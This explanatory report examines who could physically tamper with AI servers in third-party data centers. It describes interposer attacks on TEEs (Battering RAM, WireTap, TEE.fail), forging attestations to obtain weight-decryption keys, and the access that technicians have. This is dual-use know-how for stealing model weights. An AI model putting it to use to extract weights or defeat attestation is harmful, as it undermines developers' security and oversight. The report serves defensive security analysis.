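# Who can physically tamper with servers in third-party data centers

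## What does it mean to run an AI model in someone else's data center?

A data center is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Some AI developers build their own, but most of the largest rent at least part of their computing capacity, so they run their models on machines that another company owns, houses or repairs. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run its Claude models. Physical tampering here means handling the hardware to read or change what the developer wants to protect, for example by opening a server, attaching a device to it or swapping a part. Who could do this depends on who is allowed near the machines, which varies with how the companies divide the work.

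### The companies involved

A hosted AI model involves six roles. One company owns the building, and often a different one owns the servers in it. An operator runs the data center or the servers from day to day. Repair contractors, who may come from the equipment's manufacturer, replace parts that fail. A cloud provider rents computing time to the AI developer, which loads the model. One firm can hold nearly all these roles, as Google does when it runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own buildings.

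The simplest hosted case is a hyperscale cloud, which a very large cloud company designs and runs itself. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the AI chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a directory entry updated in October 2026, lists 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at the site, with computing power equivalent to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to OODA Loop, Amazon built the complex exclusively for Anthropic's models, but exclusive use is not the same as control. Amazon describes the underlying service as one in which customers rent virtual computers instead of buying and maintaining physical servers, so Amazon and any contractors it hires maintain the machines. The name on a site also doesn't reliably show who owns the machines. Oracle owns the chips at a New Mexico data center, still under construction, that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate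 New Mexico* lists under OpenAI's name.

Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", rent out AI chips and little else. CoreWeave, a prominent one, does not always own the buildings it uses. Coin Insider reported that Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that moved into hosting, has signed long-term contracts to house CoreWeave's equipment. A developer that rents from CoreWeave may therefore have its model in a building whose owner has no contract with the developer.

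In colocation, a customer rents space, power and cooling for its own servers. The customer's engineers may be hundreds of miles away, so operators sell a service called remote hands, in which their staff plug in cables, restart machines and change parts on request. An AI developer can therefore own its servers and still depend on another company's employees to handle them. Converge Digest classes Anthropic's $50 billion building program with Fluidstack, a data center startup, as colocation, with campuses in Texas and New York. It also mentions a $1.4 billion guarantee of lease payments tied to sites of Cipher Mining, a bitcoin miner. Google engaged Fluidstack to help deliver its AI chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic, and The Information reported that Google guaranteed billions of dollars of the leases and debt behind those deployments. Google has also begun to sell TPUs outright, and *TPUv7*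 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts Anthropic's purchase at more than one gigawatt.

A partnership abroad also involves a foreign company and a foreign government with authority over the site. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, plans to build a one-gigawatt cluster named Stargate UAE inside a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that, after the war with Iran, the Emirates were rethinking how and where to build the wider campus.

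### What the operator has in the building

The main asset at risk is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that encode what it can do. To answer a question, a server must load the weights from storage into memory and calculate with them. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the chip can only calculate with the decrypted numbers, so the operator's building holds a working copy for as long as the service runs, or many copies if the service is busy.

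RAND, an American research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why this copy is worth stealing. Training a model takes computing power, data and research, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights can skip all of that and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but an expert might infer it from the weights themselves. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and copying them takes time or bandwidth that somebody might notice.

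### Memory encryption, TEEs and attestation

A server's main processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules plugged into the same circuit board. Memory encryption scrambles data on its way to those modules and unscrambles it on the way back. In the version that Intel (2026) documents, the encryption engine sits inside the processor, on the direct path to memory. Data inside the processor stays readable because the processor has to work on it. The processor derives the key, which software cannot access, from a random value fused into each processor at the factory and a second value that changes when the machine restarts.

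This scheme has a known limit. It encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and each scrambled block depends on only three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, plaintext)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted bytes go out both times. Someone who sees the memory once, for example by pulling the modules out of a machine that has just lost power, learns very little, but someone who watches it for a long time can note which encrypted blocks recur and gradually build a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. Intel acknowledges this in the same document and suggests that programs mix random data into sensitive values. This makes the dictionary larger, or much less useful if the program mixes in new random data at every write.

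Memory encryption alone does not keep out the server's own system software, because the processor decrypts memory for any program with the right to read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects from being read by other software on the machine. That includes the server's operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into many virtual machines. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single application or part of one. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its own operating system, and the result is usually called a confidential virtual machine. The operator can still start it, deny it resources or switch it off.

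A developer in another city can use attestation to check that its program is running inside a TEE. The processor first takes a measurement, a short digital fingerprint of the loaded software that would change if even one character of the code changed. It puts the measurement into a report, usually with a fresh random number from the developer so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as new. The machine then signs the report with an attestation key. In Intel TDX, as described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), a small Intel program inside an SGX enclave generates this key. A second Intel program certifies it with another key, derived from secrets in that particular processor, and Intel issues a certificate for that other key. The developer follows the signatures back to Intel, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and only then releases secrets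 such as the key that unlocks the weights. Anyone who steals the attestation key can defeat the whole check by signing a valid-looking report for a machine that protects nothing.

AI models run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, not on the main processor. Nvidia's GPUs have confidential modes, but these rely on the main processor. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a non-profit task force, that on Nvidia's Blackwell generation both memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor. As a result, one of the 2025 attacks on processor TEEs "also breaks GPU attestation", according to its researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek.

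Those attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot so that every signal passes through it. A passive interposer records the traffic, which the dictionary method requires. An active one alters the traffic, for instance by making two memory addresses lead to the same place, so that an attacker can use one to reach data protected under the other. Academic teams demonstrated both kinds in 2025, and Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues put the costs at under $1,000.

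### Three assurances that people confuse

A developer might want to know that the memory is encrypted and isolated, that the machine is running the software the developer approved, and that whoever has the machine is trustworthy. An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company, argued in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that almost every discussion of trusted execution environments (TEEs) treats these three assurances as one. Chipmakers supply the first two, but standard attestation doesn't show who has the machine or whether anybody has opened it.

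Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements. The Ritual engineer observes that anyone can download the same firmware and boot it on a TDX machine in a basement, and that the resulting attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data center, because no Google signature ties the processor to a Google building. Google was reportedly working on such a link when the engineer wrote, and Microsoft's Azure already adds its own signature. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a dishonest operator relays valid attestations from one machine to vouch for a workload on another.

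The gap is narrower for an AI developer than for a member of the public, since the developer has a contract and knows which company it is paying. But the developer cannot use standard attestation to check that a particular processor is where the contract says it should be. A custody endorsement, in which the operator signs for the hardware under its control, would help with that, but it would not show whether the people around the hardware are honest. An earlier workshop paper, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025), proposed that cloud companies publish lists of their processors' identifiers, and conceded that users would still rely on the cloud company for physical protection. *Proof of Cloud* argues that this reliance is justified because a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in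 reputation and revenue than it could gain. That reasoning is sound for the company as a whole, but it applies much less to a technician who has taken a bribe or a company acting under a secret government order.

Intel and AMD both exclude interposer attacks from what their TEEs promise to protect against. Intel stated in October 2025 that such attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. When researchers extended the technique to newer DDR5 memory that month, Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no planned mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and it gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In a 2026 summary, Intel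 rates the confidentiality of memory against physical attackers as "Partial" and lists no protection against an attacker who records memory contents and replays them later. Some newer Intel processors can detect certain changes to memory, which helps against some active attacks. For the rest, Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to understand how its owner physically protects it.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

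Security specialists mostly discuss the theft of model weights using a scale from the 2024 RAND study. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop the attacker class of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces the definitions, and the table gives shortened versions.

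| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but significant access |
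| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, several years, up to $1 billion, with state-level infrastructure |

RAND's assurances are weaker for the higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most operations of the highest class.

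Tampering with a hosted server doesn't fit this scale neatly. An amateur could afford the parts for an interposer, but RAND's amateur starts with no access to the organization, and access is harder to get than the parts. A data center technician already has it. The closest match is the insider in OC3, but RAND's example there is a senior member of the developer's own research team, while the technician works for a different company, which did the hiring and the background check. RAND also warns that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to steal the weights in secret. It adds that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

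## What would an attacker have to do at the server, and what would it yield?

Two academic teams published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) in September and October 2025: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires an attacker to open a server, install an interposer and control the server's system software. The parts are cheap, but a thief who wanted a model's weights would have more trouble getting both physical access to a machine and control of its system software. The thief would gain more by stealing a small secret key than by recording the weights as they pass through memory.

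### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer to redirect some memory accesses while the server runs. *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, by the security company Kaspersky, explains that the attackers capture encrypted data from a protected program, then run their own program in the same stretch of memory so that the processor decrypts the captured data for them. They don't need the encryption key. Intel and AMD released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack the same team published in 2024, but those fixes don't stop the new interposer.

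WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the team built its equipment from second-hand electronics and extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel confirms that WireTap relies on the dictionary method, which only helps with data that takes few possible values. The method works well on a signing key that a program processes a few bits at a time, but poorly on bulk data. Kaspersky mistakenly describes WireTap as working out the memory encryption key, which would let a thief read everything on the tapped module.

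TEE.fail is the same group's extension of WireTap to DDR5 memory. In a conference poster also called *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe taking an Intel provisioning key, the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for computers with no protection. On AMD's processors, they recovered a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine. This exposes that software's secrets but doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD attestations. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

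| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| How long the device stays | As long as the thief wants to read memory | Until the thief has the key | Until the thief has the key |
| Control of system software | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
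| Sources | KU Leuven, Kaspersky | SC Media, Kaspersky | Chuang and colleagues, Goodin |

Before 2025, specialists thought this kind of equipment was far more expensive. Chuang and colleagues trace an estimate of about $170,000 to a 2019 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes tapping a memory connection to see which addresses a protected program used. The new prices are less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate, but they cover only parts, and the attack also takes skill. Chuang and colleagues describe the equipment as within reach of hobbyists, but they are specialists themselves, and they had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules before the equipment was useful. A criminal group or an intelligence service could do that work once and give a finished device to somebody with access to the building.

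Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. Goodin calls it a three-minute attack, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reprints the figure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes. The team's poster gives no duration, but it shows that the team recovered the key from a single signing operation, so the recording itself can be short. No source explains what its figure includes. A security team should therefore not count on having 15 minutes or assume that three minutes covers the whole visit.

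Downtime makes the visit longer, because ordinary servers have to be off before anyone changes a memory module. The attacker has to shut the machine down, open it, fit the device and start it again, and removing the device takes a second shutdown. Restarting also clears the memory, so the attacker has to wait for the server to load the model again before capturing it. An unplanned shutdown would probably catch the customer's attention, but one during a scheduled repair might not.

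With WireTap and TEE.fail, the thief can remove the equipment after extracting the key, and Goodin notes that nobody has to reconnect it. However, Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*, a proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, that attestation keys change whenever the chipmaker updates the platform's security software. A thief could have to repeat the extraction once developers start to require the newer version. With Battering RAM, Kaspersky explains, the thief installs the device once and can then steal data remotely, but the device has to stay in the slot, where a repair technician could find it.

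KU Leuven warns that someone such as a maintenance worker could carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace". The Ritual engineer calls interposer attacks "loud" because somebody has to bring equipment past the guards, install it on a live system and retrieve the data. Both can be true, since the attack may leave no record on the computer even though the building has a record of who came in and the customer has a record of when the server went down. A device fitted before delivery would avoid the visit.

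Chipmakers can't repair the machines already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a software patch for the processor itself) could change the encryption engine. Early versions of SGX, on personal computers, did encrypt the same data differently each time, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes, while a server may need to protect a terabyte or more. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that more complete protection would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server. The integrity mode on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM but cannot stop a device that only observes memory traffic, and Intel lists both generations among those TEE.fail covers. In September 2026, Sakurai still treated TEE.fail and Battering RAM as the practical attacks to defend against, and judged it unrealistic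 to wait for a hardware fix.

### Hands and administrator rights

The three attacks need both physical access to a server ("hands") and control of its system software ("administrator rights"), and a person can have one without the other. Intel's processors need at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. With DDR5, that means 16 channels, or separate paths to memory, and TEE.fail's equipment can observe one of them. Chuang and colleagues modified the kernel, the core of the operating system, to send the data they wanted to that channel. They also used their control of the kernel to decide when the protected program ran. Without administrator rights, someone with the same device would record about a sixteenth of the encrypted traffic and could not tell which part mattered. Battering RAM is no easier in this respect, because the attacker has to run a program on the server.

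A data center technician acting alone usually has only physical access to the servers. The administrators tend to work elsewhere and may never enter the building, so they have only administrator rights, and TEEs are a reasonable defense against them. To carry out one of these attacks, a dishonest technician would need an accomplice among the administrators or a stolen administrator password.

The operator as a company has both powers, since it can assign one employee to the rack and another to the software. So does a government that directs the operator. Such attackers also have an easier job at the rack because they can choose the machine and schedule the downtime. Goodin observes that people who attack servers they run themselves don't need stealth and can use larger equipment, which the TEE.fail team also built.

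This distinction is less clear for servers that are out of service. The provisioning key belongs to the processor, not to any customer's workload, so a thief can take it from an idle machine. Anyone who can start that machine with software they choose has administrator rights over it while it is on the bench. A technician who handles servers awaiting repair might therefore be able to carry out the attack alone, unless the operator locks the startup settings or stops vouching for a machine when it leaves the rack.

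All of this assumes that the AI developer has turned on confidential computing, which runs its workload in a TEE. One benefit is that an attacker needs both administrative control and physical access. Without a TEE, either may be enough. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can read a customer's memory without going near the hardware, and someone with only physical access can try to tap a connection that carries unencrypted data.

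### Where the weights are in an AI server

When an AI service starts, each server reads encrypted weights from storage, decrypts them in processor memory and copies them to its GPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its accelerators. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights then stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. GPUs in the same server exchange intermediate results over a faster link, which Nvidia calls NVLink, and servers exchange data over a network. The table compares ordinary operation with the confidential mode of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, used with a TEE in the main processor.

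| Place | Ordinary operation | With confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted if the developer encrypts the files | Same |
| Processor memory | Open to the server's system software | Encrypted |
| PCIe link to the GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, with access controls |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Network between servers | Encrypted only if the developer arranges it | Same |

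Sources disagree about whether confidential computing mode encrypts GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says in its introduction that the weights stay encrypted there. However, its list of what the mode encrypts on Nvidia's B200 includes copies over PCIe, the channel that carries commands to the GPU, and NVLink traffic, but not GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the mode controls which software may read the memory, but the weights are stored there unencrypted because the GPU reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. This is consistent with the B200 list, so the memory on these GPUs is access-controlled but not encrypted.

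GPU memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer. Jain and colleagues argue that someone with specialized probes, or a way around the GPU's firmware, could still recover a model's weights even in confidential mode. The physical attack they cite as a demonstration, Hermes, tapped the PCIe link instead. It reconstructed neural networks exactly from the traffic on that link, without touching the software. Confidential mode encrypts the link, so Hermes mainly threatens servers that don't use confidential mode.

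Jain and colleagues say that this describes most AI services. They attribute the low uptake to a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent, which is too much for services that have to respond quickly. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, found a much smaller slowdown. On a server with eight B200s, confidential mode slowed a well-configured service by about 1 to 3 percent, although a service running standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed. If developers can match the smaller figure on their own systems, performance is a weak reason to leave the mode off. Asad and Grunseid measured speed on a single server and did not test whether the protection works.

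These findings cover Nvidia's hardware. They don't automatically apply to Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs.

### An example with a trillion parameters

Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that the developer stores each one in two bytes. The weights then take up 2,000 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid give 183 gigabytes of usable memory for each B200, which makes 1,464 gigabytes in a server with eight. The model needs at least two servers, and the developer would probably use more to leave room for users' conversations. With four servers and an even split, each server holds 500 gigabytes of weights and each GPU holds 62.5. (Developers often compress weights to one byte or less per parameter, in which case all these figures shrink in proportion.)

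Now suppose that a thief taps one memory channel in one of the four servers. That server's 500 gigabytes pass through processor memory while the model loads. If the server spreads them evenly over 16 channels, the tapped channel carries

500 GB ÷ 16 ≈ 31 GB

or one sixty-fourth of the model. The opportunity is also short. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so at full speed a GPU could receive its whole share in about six seconds. After that, the weights that matter are in GPU memory, where the tap cannot see them.

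With a TEE, the thief could not read even those 31 gigabytes. A dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents works well against a signing key, but it would not work against the model's parameters. Each 16-byte block of encrypted memory holds eight parameters. Even if each parameter could take only a thousand plausible values, a block would have 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, possible contents. The encryption also depends on the address, so the thief would need a separate dictionary for every location in memory.

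Without confidential mode, a tap on a PCIe link would work better, because the data is readable and each GPU usually has its own link. One tap would collect 62.5 gigabytes, or one thirty-second of the model. To get the whole model, the thief would have to tap all 32 links, or return to different machines each time the model loads. A technician working alone would find that hard to hide, but an operator could do it.

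A forged attestation could yield far more. The developer might keep encrypted weights in the operator's storage and the decryption key on its own key server. The server sends the key to any machine whose attestation shows approved software in a genuine TEE. A thief who has extracted an Intel provisioning key can produce that attestation for an unprotected computer. If the key server accepts it, the thief receives the key, which may be only 32 bytes long but decrypts all 2,000 gigabytes. The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted files, which the operator already has and an outsider would have to steal.

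The key server could also request an attestation from the GPU, but in 2025 this added little. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, and ran an interface to a language model outside any TEE while still passing Nvidia's check. Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports were not bound to the virtual machine using the GPU. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk of this kind of attack.

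It matters a lot whether the key server checks which processor signed the report. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that each stolen key compromises the identity of only one processor, but that whoever checks a report can't tell that a thief signed it. If the developer accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief doesn't have to enter the data center to get a key. Anyone can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home, away from the data center's guards and cameras, and use it to impersonate a machine in the operator's building.

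A custody endorsement from the operator blocks that route. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so a key from the thief's own server would not match any processor on the operator's list. Sakurai's proposal works this way, forcing the thief to extract a key from one of the operator's own machines. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach those machines, and says the organization is responsible for keeping them out. The endorsement therefore stops outsiders, but the operator's own staff remain the people most able to carry out the attack.

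The developer can also give each of the four servers a separate key that decrypts only its quarter of the weights. Releasing one key by mistake would then expose only 500 gigabytes, and a quarter of a model is of little use on its own. However, the thief could sign four requests with the same stolen provisioning key, so the developer would also need to track which processor has requested which part and refuse unexpected requests.

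An attacker can also get a small secret that unlocks a large one without touching the attestation system. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain on which many machines share one master key inside SGX. They used the memory tap to take a private key from one machine's protected program, then used that key to obtain the master key for the whole network. An AI developer whose servers receive decryption keys in a similar way could have the same weakness. The team did not steal model weights in any of its demonstrations, and Goodin reports that the researchers attacked copies of the services, separate from the live networks. Kaspersky considered such attacks unlikely in practice because the data would have to be extremely valuable to justify tampering with hardware, but the weights of a frontier model could be that valuable.

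## Who touches the servers in an ordinary week, and what stands in their way?

In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, technicians probably make between 60 and 150 hands-on repairs a week. Many other people work near the racks but don't need to open a server. Data centers are good at keeping strangers away from the hardware, but most of their barriers do little to stop an authorized technician with a work order for the right machine.

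### People with a reason to be near the rack

Operators publish rules for only some of these groups, so parts of the table are inferences from what each job involves.

| Group | What they may open | Do they work alone? | Administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's technicians | Racks and servers | Probably, for routine repairs | Rarely, and only for the task |
| Remote-hands staff | The customer's cage, and servers on request | Often | Only if the customer lets them use a console |
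| Manufacturers' field engineers | The faulty server | Usually with an escort | Usually none beyond diagnostic tools |
| Cabling and cooling contractors | Rack doors, cable trays and pipes | Usually with an escort | None |
| Guards | Doors, and locked areas in an emergency | Yes | Over doors and cameras only |
| Cleaners | Rooms and cages | Varies by site | None |
| Building crews | Unfinished parts of the site | In crews | None |

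At its own sites, Microsoft has one team for power and cooling and another, Site Services, that repairs servers. It escorts visitors, but its own technicians don't need an escort. Separate teams administer the software, and if a technician needs to log in to Microsoft's systems, the company limits that access to the job.

Remote-hands staff do similar work on machines that belong to somebody else. According to Equinix's *About Smart Hands*, technicians at this large colocation company work inside customers' cages and replace parts, including memory. CoreSite's *Remote Hands* (2026) also offers memory swaps. A memory swap would be good cover for installing an interposer. STACK's *Remote Hands* (2025), a price list from another colocation company, lists the work at $250 an hour, or $375 outside business hours. Staff do simpler jobs, such as restarting machines and moving them to storage, "unsupervised"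 while the client is absent, but they replace components only "with appropriate guidance". Equinix customers can watch over a video link at sites that have one.

These technicians don't normally have passwords for the servers they handle. But CoreSite also sells "customer-assisted console access", which presumably means that a technician works at the server's console with the customer's help. If the customer logs in for the technician or hands over a password, the technician briefly has both the physical access and the administrator rights that the 2025 attacks require.

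Manufacturers' engineers come in for faults that the operator can't fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware failures, reports that IBM found many failures in its AI clusters needed the vendor to repair them. Small contractors get in as well. 8Dweb sends engineers to Equinix, Digital Realty, QTS and CoreSite sites, and its *Remote Hands Ticket Checklist* (2021) asks customers for 24 hours' notice and details of how the engineer will get in, such as a QR code or an escort. An escort may not be independent of the people who do repairs, since STACK's remote-hands staff also escort outside technicians.

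Cabling contractors have no reason to open a server, but they handle the network links between servers, which may carry unencrypted data. Guards control the doors. At Digital Realty, another large colocation company, security, engineering and site-management staff can use master keys in an emergency, according to its *SOC 2 Report*, an audit of 18 German sites in 2023. The guards may work for a contractor, such as Weiser Security Services at DC BLOX, according to DC BLOX's *2025 Type 2 SOC 3 Final Report*. A guard probably lacks the skill to fit an interposer but could help someone who has it by opening a door or ignoring a camera. STACK and CoreSite both offer cleaning as part of remote hands, so a cleaning request can bring someone with hardware training into the cage.

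Large AI campuses often open in phases, so building crews may work next to halls where servers are already running. AWS's *Data Center Controls*, which covers Amazon's cloud business, requires every request to admit an outsider to include a reason, a time limit and the layer of the data center the person needs to enter. If the operator enforces this rule, a building crew should never reach the server rooms.

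### How often somebody opens an AI server

Operators don't seem to publish how often they open AI servers, so an estimate has to start from interrupted training runs. During training, thousands of GPUs work in step and one fault can stop them all, so engineers count these interruptions carefully. The best-known figures are now dated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, and Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

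Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and 78 percent were again hardware-related. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, the calculation for a larger site is:

100,000 GPUs ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers

12.5 × 2.3 ≈ 29 interruptions a day

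The same paper also says that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, but doesn't explain why this differs from its other rate. The table compares both rates with other recent figures, all scaled to 100,000 GPUs.

| Source | Reported rate | Events per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 interruptions in 54 days | About 48 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | About 29 |
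| Salpekar and colleagues, at 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), citing an earlier estimate | One failure every 30 minutes | 48 |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | Hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month | 8 to 21, if the rate is per server |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) | 0.1 percent a day, down from 2 percent | About 13, if the rate is per server |

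Many interruptions are fixed without anyone going to the rack. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures without changing hardware, cites measurements showing that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of a 256-GPU system. The remaining 27 to 77 percent needed more than a restart on the same hardware. At Meta's rate of 29 interruptions a day, that would be about 8 to 22 a day, close to the range from IBM's rate.

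The rough figure of 60 to 150 repairs a week comes from this. Administrators can reset some of the remaining machines remotely, which would lower it. Operators also take machines out of use as a precaution, and *From Detection to Recovery* warns that such exclusions don't correspond neatly to broken hardware. But a failure every 18 minutes would raise the upper end to about 60 repairs a day. None of these figures includes planned upgrades or faults that never stopped a job.

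At 8 to 22 repairs a day across 12,500 servers, somebody opens the average server once every year and a half to four and a half years. A thief who needed one particular machine might wait a long time for a genuine fault, but one who could use any machine would have an opportunity every day. The BlueLM team also found that servers that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so a second visit to the same server wouldn't look strange.

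Only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified came from system memory, the modules that the interposers target. At 29 interruptions a day, that is one memory fault about every 12 days across the whole site, and at 80 a day it is one about every four days. These faults are rare enough that an operator could have a second person inspect every memory replacement. But a technician who opens a server for another repair, such as changing a drive, may also be able to reach the memory slots. PCIe devices caused 18 percent of the interruptions. Some of these were firmware problems, but technicians still have far more reason to work near the PCIe links than near the memory, and those links carry unencrypted weights when a developer doesn't use confidential computing.

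### The barriers, from the fence to the chassis

**Vetting.** Digital Realty runs background checks on new employees as far as local law allows, and CoreWeave promises an automatic check on every visitor in *Security & Compliance*. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes rescreening every two years, but it is referring to the engineers who administer its services. Such checks find past offenses and would miss someone who takes a first bribe. In a survey by AFCOM, a data center trade association, 61 percent of respondents ranked human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns, putting them ahead of ransomware for the first time in ten years (Kleyman 2026, *The New Front Line*). About 84 percent had changed their physical security requirements in the past year or two, and stricter vetting of contractors was among the most common changes.

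**Fences and doors.** Microsoft surrounds its campuses with steel and concrete fencing and requires two-factor authentication with biometrics inside the building. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, Amazon staff pass two-factor checks at least twice before they reach the server floor. Most employees have no reason to go there. At Google, one percent of employees get to visit a data center (Wong, 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*).

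Microsoft also screens everybody for metal on the way into and out of the server floor, and allows only approved devices. This should make it hard to bring in the briefcase version of TEE.fail's equipment. But a bare interposer is a small circuit board, and technicians carry circuit boards to repairs all the time, so a guard would have to recognize the interposer to stop it.

**Escorts and cameras.** An escort can stop a visitor from wandering off or opening the wrong machine, but can spot an interposer only by knowing what the inside of the server should look like. Microsoft films the front and back of every rack, which would show who opened a server and when, but perhaps not which part went into which slot. Microsoft and Digital Realty both keep recordings for at least 90 days. If somebody finds a device after that, the footage of its installation may be gone.

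Microsoft's technicians check out physical keys against their badges, so the company knows who had the key to a rack. A work ticket records which machine needed attention and why. Together, these records make an unexplained visit easy to notice. But a dishonest technician sent to fix a real fault has both a key and a valid ticket, so the visit would look routine.

**Chassis sensors.** Google (2024) assumes that an attacker may already have permission to be on the data center floor. It disables unneeded ports and, "in certain scenarios", puts racks inside locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that somebody has opened a server, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data from that machine, disconnect the rack from the network and move the work elsewhere. Google says this prevents an attacker who reaches the machine from extracting any data.

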